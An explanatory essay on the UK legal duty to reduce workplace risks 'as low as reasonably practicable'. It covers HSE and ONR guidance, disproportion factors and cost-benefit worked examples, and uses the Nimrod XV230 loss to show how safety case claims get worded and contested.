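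HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to save five members of staff from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. HSE concludes that a duty holder should presume that it will adopt a measure, and drop it only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate, rather than balance costs against benefits in the ordinary way. Some assessments express the necessary disproportion as a multiple of the benefit, but ONR acknowledges that there is no definitive legal guidance on how large it must be.

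### Money, time and trouble

A company may count more than the purchase price of a measure. ONR allows a nuclear operator to include installation, training and the profit it loses while the plant is shut down. If the operator would have shut the plant anyway, the only shutdown cost it may include is that of extending or moving the shutdown. "Trouble" can be a small burden that recurs. HSE gives the example of the daily supervision needed to make sure that workers wear their ear defenders.

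Only the duty holder's own sacrifice counts. When different companies own neighbouring sites, ONR requires each to make its own case, and neither can argue against a safety measure by counting what the other spends on controlling the same risk.

ONR also holds all duty holders to the same standard, whatever their size and whether or not they can afford the measure. This follows from Asquith's test, which weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it and leaves out the owner's wealth. If a £20,000 ventilation system is reasonably practicable for a prosperous cold store, it is equally so for one that is losing money, because the ammonia poses the same risk to the fitter. A rule that took account of wealth would give the least protection to people who work for the financially weakest companies, and would encourage a corporate group to put its most dangerous work into a subsidiary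 with no assets.

In practice, a duty holder's finances do have some influence. ONR accepts that a duty holder may struggle to prioritise several improvements and find the means to carry them out, and it sometimes counts this under "time" or "trouble". A company with little cash may therefore be able to justify doing the work later, but it cannot use lack of money as a reason never to do it. Wealth can also count against a company. The trial judge in Mrs Baker's case noted that Courtaulds had the resources to look beyond the official limit and reach its own view of the danger.

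### ALARP and SFAIRP

The 1974 Act uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", which specialists shorten to SFAIRP. Engineers use "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE calls the two phrases interchangeable except in formal legal documents, and ONR agrees that they require the same tests, though a prosecutor has to use the words of the legislation. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of hazardous installations, states that "when risks are SFAIRP they are also ALARP".

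Some Australian engineers disagree. They argue that ALARP focuses people on the level of risk, so an assessor estimates the risk, compares it with a target and stops once it is low enough. They say SFAIRP focuses people on precautions, so a company lists everything it could do and adopts each measure unless it has a good reason not to. Australian rail operators work under the SFAIRP wording. The rail regulator's guideline has included advice on how the two terms are related since 2014. The current version is ONRSR's *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021).

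Suppose the cold store company estimates the fitter's yearly risk of death from an ammonia leak at 1 in 200,000, which is below its internal target of 1 in 100,000, and that a £500 valve would halve the risk. An assessor who understands ALARP as a target would not require the valve, because the target has already been met. The company would have to fit it under SFAIRP, and also under ALARP as HSE and ONR define it, because £500 is a small sacrifice and the risk would fall. The Australian engineers describe a mistake that people make with ALARP, and the law does not accept that mistake as a defence.

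Conversely, if the company has taken every reasonable precaution and the fitter's risk is still 1 in 500, it has done what is reasonably practicable under either wording, but the risk remains unacceptable under the tolerability framework. ALARP is therefore not a particular level of risk. ONR says that a risk reduced to ALARP can still be unacceptable, and that a broadly acceptable risk may not yet be ALARP.

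The wording can still affect what a company finds. If its risk estimate leaves out leaks during deliveries, an assessor who starts from the estimate may see a reassuringly low figure and look no further, while one who starts from a list of possible precautions may come across a better hose coupling and ask why nobody has fitted it. That is a good reason to start with the precautions, which an engineer can do under either name. SFAIRP still requires an estimate of the risk, since somebody has to judge how much risk a measure would avert before deciding that it costs too much.

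### What a company asserts when it writes "ALARP"

In law, "the risks are ALARP" means roughly that the company has considered what more it could do about every material risk it could reasonably foresee. It also means that the company can prove, from what it knew or ought to have known, that each further measure would have involved a sacrifice grossly disproportionate to the risk averted. (Lord Mance would omit "grossly".) The claim is therefore largely about measures the company has not taken. A long list of detectors, fans and alarms does little to support it without an explanation of why the company stopped there. ONR reduces the test to asking what more the duty holder could do and why it should not do it.

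No statute expressly requires a document that demonstrates ALARP, but ONR expects the safety case to contain the evidence. A company on trial would also have to produce evidence that it had met the duty. If nobody recorded why the company rejected an extra valve, for example, its lawyers would have to reconstruct the reasons after the accident.

HSE warns its staff that a risk which is ALARP will sometimes still cause harm, so an accident does not in itself show that a company's ALARP claim was false. After an accident, a court may still examine the company's judgement, and the company bears the burden of proof. ONR, which enforces the duty from day to day, accepts that a court may have the final decision. Its approval therefore does not settle the matter, although its view of good practice is likely to be persuasive in court.

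A careful company cannot be sure how that decision will go. Lord Clarke observed that the scientific understanding of noise and hearing had scarcely changed since 1970, yet the judges who heard Mrs Baker's claim disagreed. Over its three stages, five of the nine judges thought that her employer had broken the Factories Act. The employer won because three of the other four formed the majority in the Supreme Court.

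## How an ALARP claim is demonstrated

A company demonstrates ALARP by answering ONR's two questions in writing: what more it could do, and why it should not do it. Most employers can answer briefly. The detailed advice in HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* is for unusual work where good practice is not yet settled, and for sites that risk disaster, such as petrochemical and nuclear plants.

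HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) sets out the order of work for high-hazard sites like these. The company first reviews how accidents could happen and what it already does about them. It then identifies the relevant good practice and complies with it as far as it applies. Finally, it considers whether other measures would reduce the risk further, and adopts those that are reasonably practicable.

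### Searching for options

An ALARP claim covers every measure a company has not taken, including those nobody has thought of. In *ALARP* (2015), Australia's offshore safety regulator expects an operator to show by reasoned argument that there are no other practical measures it could reasonably take. No company can prove this outright. It can only show that it searched properly and found nothing else it ought to do, so the claim is only as strong as the search. If the cold store's engineers compared three makes of gas detector but never asked whether the plant could run on less ammonia, the ALARP claim would be unsupported even if the comparison were faultless.

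In its note for inspectors of hazardous installations, HSE treats the risks as ALARP if neither the inspectors nor the operator can identify a further measure that looks reasonable at first sight. Whether a risk counts as ALARP therefore depends partly on how inventive they are. HSE tries to limit this problem by having teams do the search, with face-to-face discussions wherever there is an appreciable risk of an accident that kills many people. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, advice on major chemical sites that it has since withdrawn, inspectors could also consult a database of risk reduction measures and another of their costs. HSE thought then that only a minority of operators would have nothing further they could do short of shutting the plant, so a safety case with no rejected options probably reflects a poor search.

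ONR calls the search for safety measures "optioneering", and expects the most rigour where good practice is missing or the operator has not met it. The operator should record every option it considered, including partial measures and combinations, and take into account the time each would need. A quick, simple measure may be worth having while the operator builds a better one. For offshore installations, HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in 2006, also call for a range of possible measures, an analysis of the safety benefit of each, and a judgement on whether each is reasonably practicable.

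The order in which engineers consider the options also matters. The method in HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, which is about design, is to start with the safest practicable option and adopt it unless the company can show that it is not reasonably practicable. If the company can show this, it moves to the next safest. For a new cold store, the engineers would first ask whether it needs ammonia at all, then whether it could use less. They would consider detectors and valves later, and breathing masks last. An engineer who starts with the cheapest option and works up is likely to stop at the first one that seems good enough. HSE adds that it is hard to see how anyone could show a risk to be ALARP without mentioning the discarded options.

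### Relevant good practice

In most workplaces the search for controls is short because others have already done it. Relevant good practice means the controls that normally reduce a given risk to ALARP in similar circumstances. ONR says that "good" here means good enough to satisfy the law. Best practice is a higher standard, which inspectors should not normally demand.

Among sources of good practice, Approved Codes of Practice carry the most weight, followed by regulators' published guidance, then standards and industry guidance, and finally well-established unwritten practice. Only the approved codes have a special legal status. HSE explains that if a prosecutor proves that an employer did not follow the relevant part of a code, the court will find the employer at fault unless it can show that it complied with the law in some other way.

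A company that follows good practice keeps its legal duty but does not have to weigh the risk against the sacrifice again, because others have already done so. HSE recognises a practice only if its scope is clear and it takes account of the risks, the costs and what is technically feasible. A company may choose a different approach, but it then has to show that its own measures are at least as effective, and it cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to argue for doing less.

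HSE warns companies not to assume that a practice is good because everyone in their industry follows it. A higher standard adopted by a few employers does not automatically bind the rest, and HSE tells its staff not to enforce such a standard until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. In its design guidance, however, HSE considers it reasonable to ask other companies whether the best performers' standard has now become good practice. A company whose competitor has adopted a higher standard cannot be certain which of these two positions an inspector will take.

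Older plant may not have to meet the current standard in full. It may not be reasonably practicable, for example, to rebuild a thirty-year-old plant room to that standard, but the company still has to compare the room with the standard and look for partial upgrades.

Good practice helps less with novel systems because it comes from experience. People have to run similar plant for some time, find out how it fails, and agree with the regulator on which controls are worth their cost. Nobody has done this for a new technology, so there is no earlier judgement about which controls are worthwhile to rely on. For such technology, ONR regards any existing good practice as usually only a starting point.

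A system can also be novel even when all its parts are familiar. Suppose the cold store replaces its forklift drivers with robots that work in the dark. There are standards for refrigeration and for robots, but an engineer could follow both and never consider that a robot might drive into an ammonia pipe when nobody is there to smell the leak. HSE's design guidance warns that joining separate systems may increase the risk, and asks for an explicit assessment of the combined system.

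If there is no good practice to rely on, the company has to work from first principles and compare the sacrifice each measure requires with the risk it would avert. Where an accident could be very serious, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that a failure is improbable.

### Reasons for refusing a measure

An operator can often justify rejecting a safety measure without calculation, such as when the measure would achieve almost nothing at great expense or would create a danger of its own. Oil & Gas UK, the offshore industry's trade association, gives an example in its *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014). Adding an undersea shut-off valve to an existing oil pipeline might protect the platform's crew, but it would endanger the divers installing it. ONR treats the ALARP judgement as mainly qualitative and does not expect a cost-benefit analysis in most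 cases.

When the answer is less obvious, a company can put money on both sides. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, it may treat a measure as not worth doing if

cost of the measure ÷ value of the harm it prevents > disproportion factor

The disproportion factor is the number of pounds the company must be ready to spend to prevent one pound's worth of harm. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis it would be 1. For a fatal accident, the value of the harm prevented is the reduction in the accident's yearly frequency, multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause, the number of years the measure will last and the money value of preventing one death.

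In an illustrative example, the cold store's engineers estimate that a major ammonia release would kill 20 people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. For £400,000 the company could install a system that detects a break in the pipework and automatically closes off the damaged section. This would halve the chance to 1 in 20,000 a year for the plant's remaining 30 years.

The system reduces the chance of the accident by 1 in 20,000 a year. The accident would kill 20 people, so the system prevents 0.001 expected deaths a year, or 0.03 over 30 years. Its chance of preventing the accident in those 30 years is about 1 in 700. At £2 million per death prevented, without discounting, the benefit is £60,000, and the system costs 6.7 times as much.

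The company need not spend more than £60,000 at a factor of 1, or more than £180,000 at a factor of 3, so in either case it may refuse the system. At a factor of 10 it must be ready to spend up to £600,000, so it has to install the system.

### Where the numbers come from

The £2 million is a round figure. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the current official value for a fatal injury at £2,264,000 at 2025 prices, made up of £1,694,000 in human cost and £570,000 in financial cost, such as lost output. With the official value, the benefit rises to about £68,000 and the cost is 5.9 times the benefit, so none of the three answers changes. However, HSE's checklist still contains a value from 2003, £1,336,800, and a company that used it today would undervalue each death by about two-fifths.

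The example above leaves out injuries, which a real analysis must include. In the checklist's example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year for 25 years. Eliminating that risk is worth £9,283. The deaths account for £6,684 of this, so including the injuries raises the value by nearly 40 per cent. The company must also subtract from the measure's cost any money the measure saves it, such as by preventing damage to its own plant, and may not count the extra cost of a more luxurious version than safety needs.

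Discounting, which gives less weight to costs and benefits in later years, can reverse the result. HSE accepts the Treasury's rate of 3.5 per cent a year for money, but uses an effective rate of 1.5 per cent for health and safety benefits, because people value safety more as they become richer. HSE's *Cost-benefits detailed analysis*, written for proposals to change the rules on reporting accidents, also uses both rates. At 1.5 per cent, the cold store's benefit falls from £60,000 to about £48,000 and the ratio becomes 8.3, so the system is still required at a factor of 10. If the company wrongly discounted the benefit at 3.5 per cent, the benefit would be about £37,000 and the ratio 10.9, and the company would appear entitled to refuse the system.

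The disproportion factor, which the law does not fix, matters more than any of these. ONR reports the best-known figures, which John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry. He proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public about 2 where the risk is low and around 10 where it is higher. HSE's inspectors of hazardous installations start from at least 1, or possibly 2, for risks close to the broadly acceptable region, and at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable region. Between those points they use professional judgement. HSE's withdrawn chemical guidance said that it was still unclear how the factor rises between the two ends.

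These figures give different answers for the cold store. If all 20 people are workers, the company can refuse the system using Locke's factor of 3. But in the checklist's example, also with 20 deaths, HSE uses a factor of 10 because the consequences are so severe, and requires the company to justify anything smaller. If the 20 are neighbours who are at home all day, this accident alone exposes each of them to a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the upper limit for the public, and Locke's figures also point to a factor of about 10. The £400,000 decision therefore depends on the factor, which the company has to choose and defend.

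### When nobody knows the frequency

The accident frequency is usually the least certain number in the calculation because major accidents are rare and provide little data. HSE accepts that an estimate of it may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the cold store's decision, assuming the system halves the frequency in every case.

| Chance of the accident now | Deaths prevented over 30 years | Benefit | Cost ÷ benefit | Factor 1 | Factor 3 | Factor 10 |
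|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 0.3 | £600,000 | 0.67 | Install | Install | Install |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.03 | £60,000 | 6.7 | May refuse | May refuse | Install |
| 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.003 | £6,000 | 67 | May refuse | May refuse | May refuse |

If the engineers' estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the calculation cannot establish whether the company must install the system at any of the three disproportion factors. It is more useful to calculate the frequency at which the answer would change. At a disproportion factor of 3, the company would have to install the system if the chance of the accident were about 1 in 4,500 a year or higher. The engineers can then discuss whether they are confident that the true figure is lower, which is easier to judge than whether it is exactly 1 in 10,000.

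Under HSE's checklist, a ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than the uncertainty in the inputs is not a compelling reason to refuse a measure, unless the company has used the extreme value. Some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. The cold store's ratio of 6.7 is only 2.2 times Locke's factor of 3 for workers, so even a company that could justify using that factor would have a weak case for refusing.

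HSE defends using a higher factor for higher risks partly because it compensates for imprecise estimates. But HSE notes in a footnote that the greatest uncertainties generally concern unlikely accidents with severe consequences. Such an accident may produce a low calculated risk for each person, and so get a low factor, even though engineers know least about its frequency. HSE partly makes up for this by giving extra weight to accidents that could kill many people. When the uncertainty is large, it also expects companies to adopt measures that look reasonable at first sight.

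### Buying the cheaper measure first

Suppose the company could also spend £900,000 on a design that eliminates the risk of a major release. Over 30 years this would prevent 0.06 expected deaths, a benefit valued at £120,000. The cost is 7.5 times the benefit, so at a factor of 10 the company has to adopt the design. But if the company has already installed the £400,000 system, only half the original risk remains. The £900,000 design would then cost 15 times its benefit of £60,000, and the company could refuse it.

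Oil & Gas UK recognises that options can depend on one another in this way, and suggests considering how certain each benefit is and whether the measure prevents accidents or only limits their effects. HSE's stricter rule requires the company to compare every option with the present situation and adopt the option or combination that leaves the lowest residual risk without grossly disproportionate cost. HSE will not accept a less protective option merely because it is much cheaper. On the figures above, a company that follows the rule chooses the £900,000 design from the start. The rule is harder to enforce when the cheaper system was installed ten years ago for good reasons and the better design has just become available.

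### Reverse ALARP

Now suppose the company installed the £400,000 system and nothing else. After 27 years it breaks down, and a repair would cost £150,000. The plant will close in three years, over which a working system would prevent 0.003 expected deaths, worth £6,000. The repair costs 25 times the benefit, so the company calls it grossly disproportionate and runs the plant without the system. The chance of a major release goes back up to 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers call it "reverse ALARP" when a company uses the test for adding safeguards to justify doing without one it already has. The company could use a similar calculation to justify switching off a working system to save on maintenance.

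Oil & Gas UK considers such arguments inappropriate in an ALARP demonstration. It reasons that the company must still meet good practice, and that repairing the safeguard must be good practice because the company installed it in the first place. A company may leave the safeguard out only if the reason for it has changed, for example because the hazard no longer exists. HSE regards relaxing a control as exceptional. Its examples are new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, and a large fall in the number of people at risk.

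The trade association's reasoning goes slightly too far. Companies sometimes install more than good practice requires, and HSE allows them to drop from a higher standard they set themselves to one it accepts as ALARP. So an existing safeguard is not necessarily required by law, but the company once judged it worth having and should have to explain what has changed apart from the cost of keeping it.

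A short remaining life can excuse a company from adding a safeguard but not from repairing one, and the reason for this difference is less obvious. ONR may accept that an improvement is not worth making at a plant whose closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years, provided the risk remains below its upper limit. The arithmetic is the same for a repair. HSE's rule that comparisons start from the present situation also seems to favour the company, because the system is already broken.

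The best answer probably comes from the incentives each rule would create. A company cannot choose how old its plant is, but it controls the maintenance. If it could count a breakdown as the new starting point, it would have a reason to let safeguards decay towards the end of a plant's life. It could then argue separately that each one was not worth restoring because few years were left, even though plants tend to outlive their planned closing dates. Treating good practice as a minimum prevents this, because the company must keep the protection that people at the plant already rely on, whatever the cost-benefit calculation shows.

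### A weak statement and a strong one

The cold store company could write this about the ammonia release:

> The plant has gas detectors, alarms, extractor fans and remote shut-off valves, all to industry standards. The chance of a major release is 1 in 10,000 a year, well below the limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers. A cost-benefit analysis shows that further measures would be grossly disproportionate. The risk is therefore tolerable and ALARP.

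Almost all of this statement describes what the company has done. It names no measure that the company rejected, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone looked for further measures. The cost-benefit analysis could have used a disproportion factor of 1. The statement also compares the frequency of one accident with a limit that applies to a worker's total risk on the site.

A stronger statement, in which all 20 people are workers, might read:

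> We estimate the chance of a release that kills about 20 workers at 1 in 10,000 a year, but it could be ten times higher or lower. A fitter's total risk of death from all hazards on the site is about 1 in 15,000 a year, and would remain below 1 in 1,000 even at the higher figure. The plant meets the current refrigeration standard. Our engineers, two fitters and an outside specialist listed 13 further measures, starting with the removal of ammonia. We have adopted ten. We will also install automatic isolation by June, and will staff the plant room day and night until then. Automatic isolation will cost £400,000, which is 6.7 times its benefit, but we found no good reason to use a factor below 10 for an accident that could kill 20 people. We reject the other two measures. Changing to another refrigerant would cost £15 million, which is 125 times its benefit, or 12.5 times if a release were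 ten times as likely. A second wall around the plant room would slow the fitters' escape and put them at more risk than it removed. We will reconsider both when we next replace major plant, or sooner if we learn of a relevant accident elsewhere.

This version could still be wrong. The specialist may have missed a fourteenth measure, and an inspector may dispute the cost of the new refrigerant or ask why nobody considered using less ammonia. But the text gives the inspector enough detail to raise these points, and the company would have to answer them before it could keep claiming that the risk is ALARP.

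## From "the risks are ALARP" to "the system is safe"

The stronger statement about the ammonia plant contains two claims: the fitter's total risk is below the workers' limit, and the company has a good reason for refusing each remaining measure. Each claim can be true or false independently of the other, so there are four combinations. In the table, "tolerable" has the narrow meaning many engineers give it, a total risk below the upper limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker.

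| Combination | Example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable and ALARP | A forklift driver's yearly risk of death is 1 in 50,000. The company has separated trucks from people on foot and can justify refusing everything else on its list. | Carry on, and review the risk as circumstances and techniques change. |
| Tolerable but not ALARP | A roof worker's risk is 1 in 5,000. A guard rail would cost £800, and nobody has fitted one. | Fit the rail, and keep people away from the edge until then. |
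| ALARP but not tolerable | A diver who clears the cooling-water intake runs a risk of 1 in 400, even with every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate. | Change the work or stop it, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. |
| Neither | A welder who repairs old ammonia pipes runs a risk of 1 in 200. Draining the pipes first would cost a few hundred pounds. | Stop the work, and restart only if the risk with drained pipes passes both tests. |

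The upper limit can require a company to reduce a risk when ALARP alone would not, as the diver's case shows. Suppose an underwater robot could do the job for £3 million over 20 years. The diver's risk over that time comes to 0.05 expected deaths, worth £100,000 at £2 million per death. The robot therefore costs 30 times its benefit, and under ALARP alone the company could refuse it even at a disproportion factor of 10. The limit removes that defence, so the company has to buy the robot, cool the plant some other way or close it.

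The roof worker's case is much more common, because few British workers run a risk above the limit. It is also the case where the two meanings of "tolerable" conflict. Under HSE's full definition, which includes ALARP as a condition, only the forklift driver's risk is tolerable. An engineer who uses the narrow meaning would call the roof worker's risk "tolerable but not ALARP". HSE and the engineer would both tell the company to fit the rail, but they might disagree about whether anyone should be on the roof while the rail is on order. In 2008 the RAF and a coroner disagreed in a similar way about a fleet of aircraft.

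### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and XV230, the first to enter RAF service, had been flying since October 1969. In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the summary of his official review, Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and collected in a bay containing a very hot air duct. The crew could not reach the bay, and it had no fire suppression system.

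The danger had built up in three stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace connected a cooling pack to it in about 1979 and added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. New regulations in September 2002 required military aircraft to have safety cases, and Haddon-Cave considered the Nimrod's safety case the best opportunity to notice the combined effect of these changes.

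BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work. The Nimrod project team, which supported the aircraft within the Ministry of Defence, was responsible for the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review that the London Review of Books printed in *Normalisation of Deviance*.

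BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot duct, was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left Open or Unclassified. QinetiQ sent someone with an inadequate briefing to the critical meeting, and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

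The project team then had to deal with the outstanding hazards itself. It classed H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought it "plainly was not". The coroner later found that the hazard log, the running record of hazards and their controls, was based on the assumption that the bay had a fire detection and suppression system, which it had never had.

H73 probably belonged in the last row of the table. The risk was too high, and after the crash the Ministry found that it could remove the immediate danger by no longer refuelling Nimrods in the air or using their hot air system in flight. Giving up air-to-air refuelling was a military sacrifice, but the Ministry kept the fleet in service without it, so it is hard to call that sacrifice grossly disproportionate to the risk of a fire that could kill everyone on board.

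Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the conclusion treated the safety case as paperwork. His chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* also describes the pressure they were under. The logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20 per cent while the ageing Nimrods flew more and stayed in service longer than planned. An RAF review team had warned in 1998 that the force was trying to sustain its old level of activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. The warning was dismissed at the time as "crew-room level, emotive comment".

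### "Tolerably safe"

After the crash, QinetiQ examined the Nimrod's fuel system and made 30 recommendations. In December 2007 Des Browne, the Defence Secretary, told the Commons that QinetiQ had confirmed the fuel system was safe to operate in light of the measures taken since the crash. Angus Robertson, the MP for the area around the Nimrods' base, later told the Commons that the report came out only after a freedom of information request. He said QinetiQ had written that the aircraft would not be fully safe until the Ministry had carried out the recommendations.

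Group Captain Hickman, who by then led the project team, gave evidence at the inquest in May 2008. In the aviation forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, nigegilb (2008) posted what he described as the official transcript, warning that it might contain errors. In this version, Hickman testifies that the aircraft "is airworthy but it is not yet ALARP", and that an aircraft is fit to fly if it is "tolerably safe". When the coroner, Andrew Walker, asks whether "tolerable" and "ALARP" mean the same thing, Hickman replies that they differ. He uses "tolerably safe" for the amount of risk the RAF is running, and ALARP for a goal he hopes to reach on most measures by the end of the year.

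A barrister named Rawlinson told the inquest that the military regulations defined an airworthy aircraft as one whose risk was both tolerable and ALARP. The coroner agreed. *Coroner Delivers Scathing Indictment of UK Nimrod Fleet, Procedures*, published by Defense Industry Daily, quotes his verdict. He found that XV230 had never been airworthy, and saw no alternative but to recommend that the whole fleet stop flying until it met the ALARP standard.

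Ministers rejected the recommendation the same day. In statements issued by the Ministry of Defence, Bob Ainsworth, the armed forces minister, apologised to the families for the failings that had led to the crash and said the Nimrod was safe with the measures now in place. Browne and Air Marshal Sir Barry Thornton, the RAF's most senior engineer, also called it safe. None of them used the words "tolerable" or "ALARP". The families of the dead and of the crews still flying therefore heard from ministers that the aircraft was safe, and from the officer in charge of supporting it that its risks were not yet as low as reasonably practicable. Anyone unfamiliar with the terms would think one of these statements had to be wrong.

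Whether Hickman contradicted himself depends on which definition of "tolerable" he was using. The Ministry's 2007 safety standard defined it as a band of risk between "unacceptable" and "broadly acceptable", and a risk can be in that band before anyone has reduced it to ALARP. By that definition his evidence makes sense. It still does not show that the aircraft should have been flying, because the same standard required contractors to reduce every risk to ALARP. But the Ministry of Defence (2013) also used HSE's broader definition, under which people who tolerate a risk must reduce it further if and when they can.

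A Ministry procedure of September 2002 reportedly used "tolerably safe" only for equipment that had met its safety targets and whose risks had been shown to be ALARP. If so, "tolerably safe but not ALARP" contradicted the Ministry's earlier usage, although "tolerably safe" had apparently gone from the procedure by 2005. Haddon-Cave reportedly also rejected the combination, writing in his full review that risks are either tolerable and ALARP or intolerable. An anonymous contributor to the same forum thread recalled several project teams calling their aircraft "tolerably safe" as though this were an achievement. That is weak evidence of a wider habit, but Hickman's testimony suggests that at least one team used the phrase this way.

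### May an aircraft fly while the work is unfinished?

Haddon-Cave nevertheless sided with the Ministry about grounding the fleet. He wrote that the coroner's recommendation rested on a misunderstanding of ALARP, apparently because an operator has a reasonable time to reduce a risk. But when Lord Justice Asquith listed "money, time or trouble" in *Edwards*, he was describing the burden a precaution places on the owner. A measure may be less practicable because it takes a year to install, but this does not make it acceptable to run the risk for that year.

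The operator needs a separate argument for the waiting period, justifying each measure it could take today but does not, including stopping work. If the RAF had kept the Nimrods on the ground until the end of 2008, it would have avoided about seven months of whatever risk remained after the first emergency measures. It would also have lost the aircraft's help in Afghanistan, where Ainsworth said the Nimrod was saving lives every day. The RAF could have claimed that the remaining risk was ALARP if it could show that losing this help was grossly disproportionate to the risk avoided.

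The Ministry of Defence's *Journey to ALARP* (2019) takes this position, advising project teams to keep a risk ALARP "at any moment in time" while progressively reducing it. On this view, Hickman conceded more than he needed to. He could have said that the risk was ALARP that day, given the measures already in force, and would be lower once the permanent modifications were made. By describing the aircraft as "not yet ALARP", he accepted that something reasonably practicable remained undone, so it was logical for the coroner to ask why the aircraft was still flying.

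He would still have had to defend the timetable. According to Robertson, when someone asked at the inquest whether the work could go faster, Hickman replied, "No, it is driven by resources." ONR accepts a lack of resources as a reason for delaying an improvement in some circumstances, but a duty holder who relies on this has to explain why more money or people could not reasonably have shortened the delay. The coroner would have learned more from that explanation than from the words "tolerably safe".

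Ministers later made the argument that Hickman had not made. In July 2008, according to nigegilb, Ainsworth claimed in a Commons debate that the Nimrod was ALARP and therefore airworthy. The following year, a shortage of replacement fuel seals delayed two sets of modifications that the Ministry of Defence had planned to finish by 31 March. The Ministry grounded some of the aircraft, which Ainsworth said was necessary for the risks to "remain tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable". The argument for flying unmodified aircraft had assumed that they would be modified by a certain date, so it no longer covered aircraft that missed that date.

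### "Acceptably safe" and "safe"

Many safety case authors prefer the top-level claim that a system is "acceptably safe". The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* uses this wording in its definition of a safety case, followed by the familiar "for a given application in a given context". The claim means that the remaining risks meet a criterion that someone with the authority to do so has accepted for that use. It does not specify the criterion, so the author has to state it elsewhere. For a British operator the criterion will often be "tolerable and ALARP", and the two claims then mean the same thing.

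The word "acceptably" can mislead readers who know HSE's vocabulary, in which an acceptable risk needs less attention than a tolerable one. An "acceptably safe" system may have risks that are only tolerable, but the phrase suggests more strongly than "tolerable and ALARP" that the work of reducing risk is finished.

The claim is easy to shorten further. An engineer might write that the identified risks from flying the aircraft without refuelling in the air, and with the hot air system off, are tolerable and ALARP. A manager might then report that the aircraft is acceptably safe as currently operated, and a minister might announce that it is safe. The manager's version omits the restriction to identified risks, and the minister's also omits the conditions of use and the fact that some risk remains. None of them has to lie, because in ordinary speech a "safe" aircraft is one whose risk is low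 enough, not zero. But people who hear only that the aircraft is safe can't tell what would make the claim false.

In an extreme case of this, Ainsworth said of the Nimrod in May 2008 that "if it was not safe we would not be flying it". The decision to fly should follow from evidence of safety, but he offered the decision as the evidence. Ministers could have given the same assurance before the crash, and it would have been wrong.

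### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that framing the claim as "the system is safe" is harmful because it encourages confirmation bias. People who set out to prove that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. Honest engineers are as prone to this as anyone. Leveson would have them try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do when they search for hazards. She also doubted that safety cases help regulators, and Sujan (2016) cites her among the critics who found little evidence that they do.

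The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* makes a related complaint about a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) called military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people writing them argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking why it might not be. He had the same worry about goal structuring notation, a way of drawing a safety argument as boxes below the claim they support. He had seen diagrams yards long, and thought their complexity gave people false comfort.

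Practitioners accept much of this criticism, but they blame poor practice more than the method. Tim Kelly and John McDermid, at the University of York, advised that a safety case for an old aircraft should begin with the hazards, their causes and their controls, and point out where the controls are inadequate. In their view, no system is absolutely safe, so the author should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe. Kelly also wanted somebody other than the author to challenge the assumptions, and found that people with the skill to do so were often missing. Other practitioners have tried to build the challenge into the argument. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, for example, ask authors to look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and to record how they answered each one.

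The Military Aviation Authority explains safety cases by comparing them with a trial. In a trial, the defence lawyer is openly biased, but this does little harm because a prosecutor argues the other side. A safety case has no prosecutor, so it depends on an independent adviser, an auditor or a regulator to challenge it, and they may not do so. At Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector said that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

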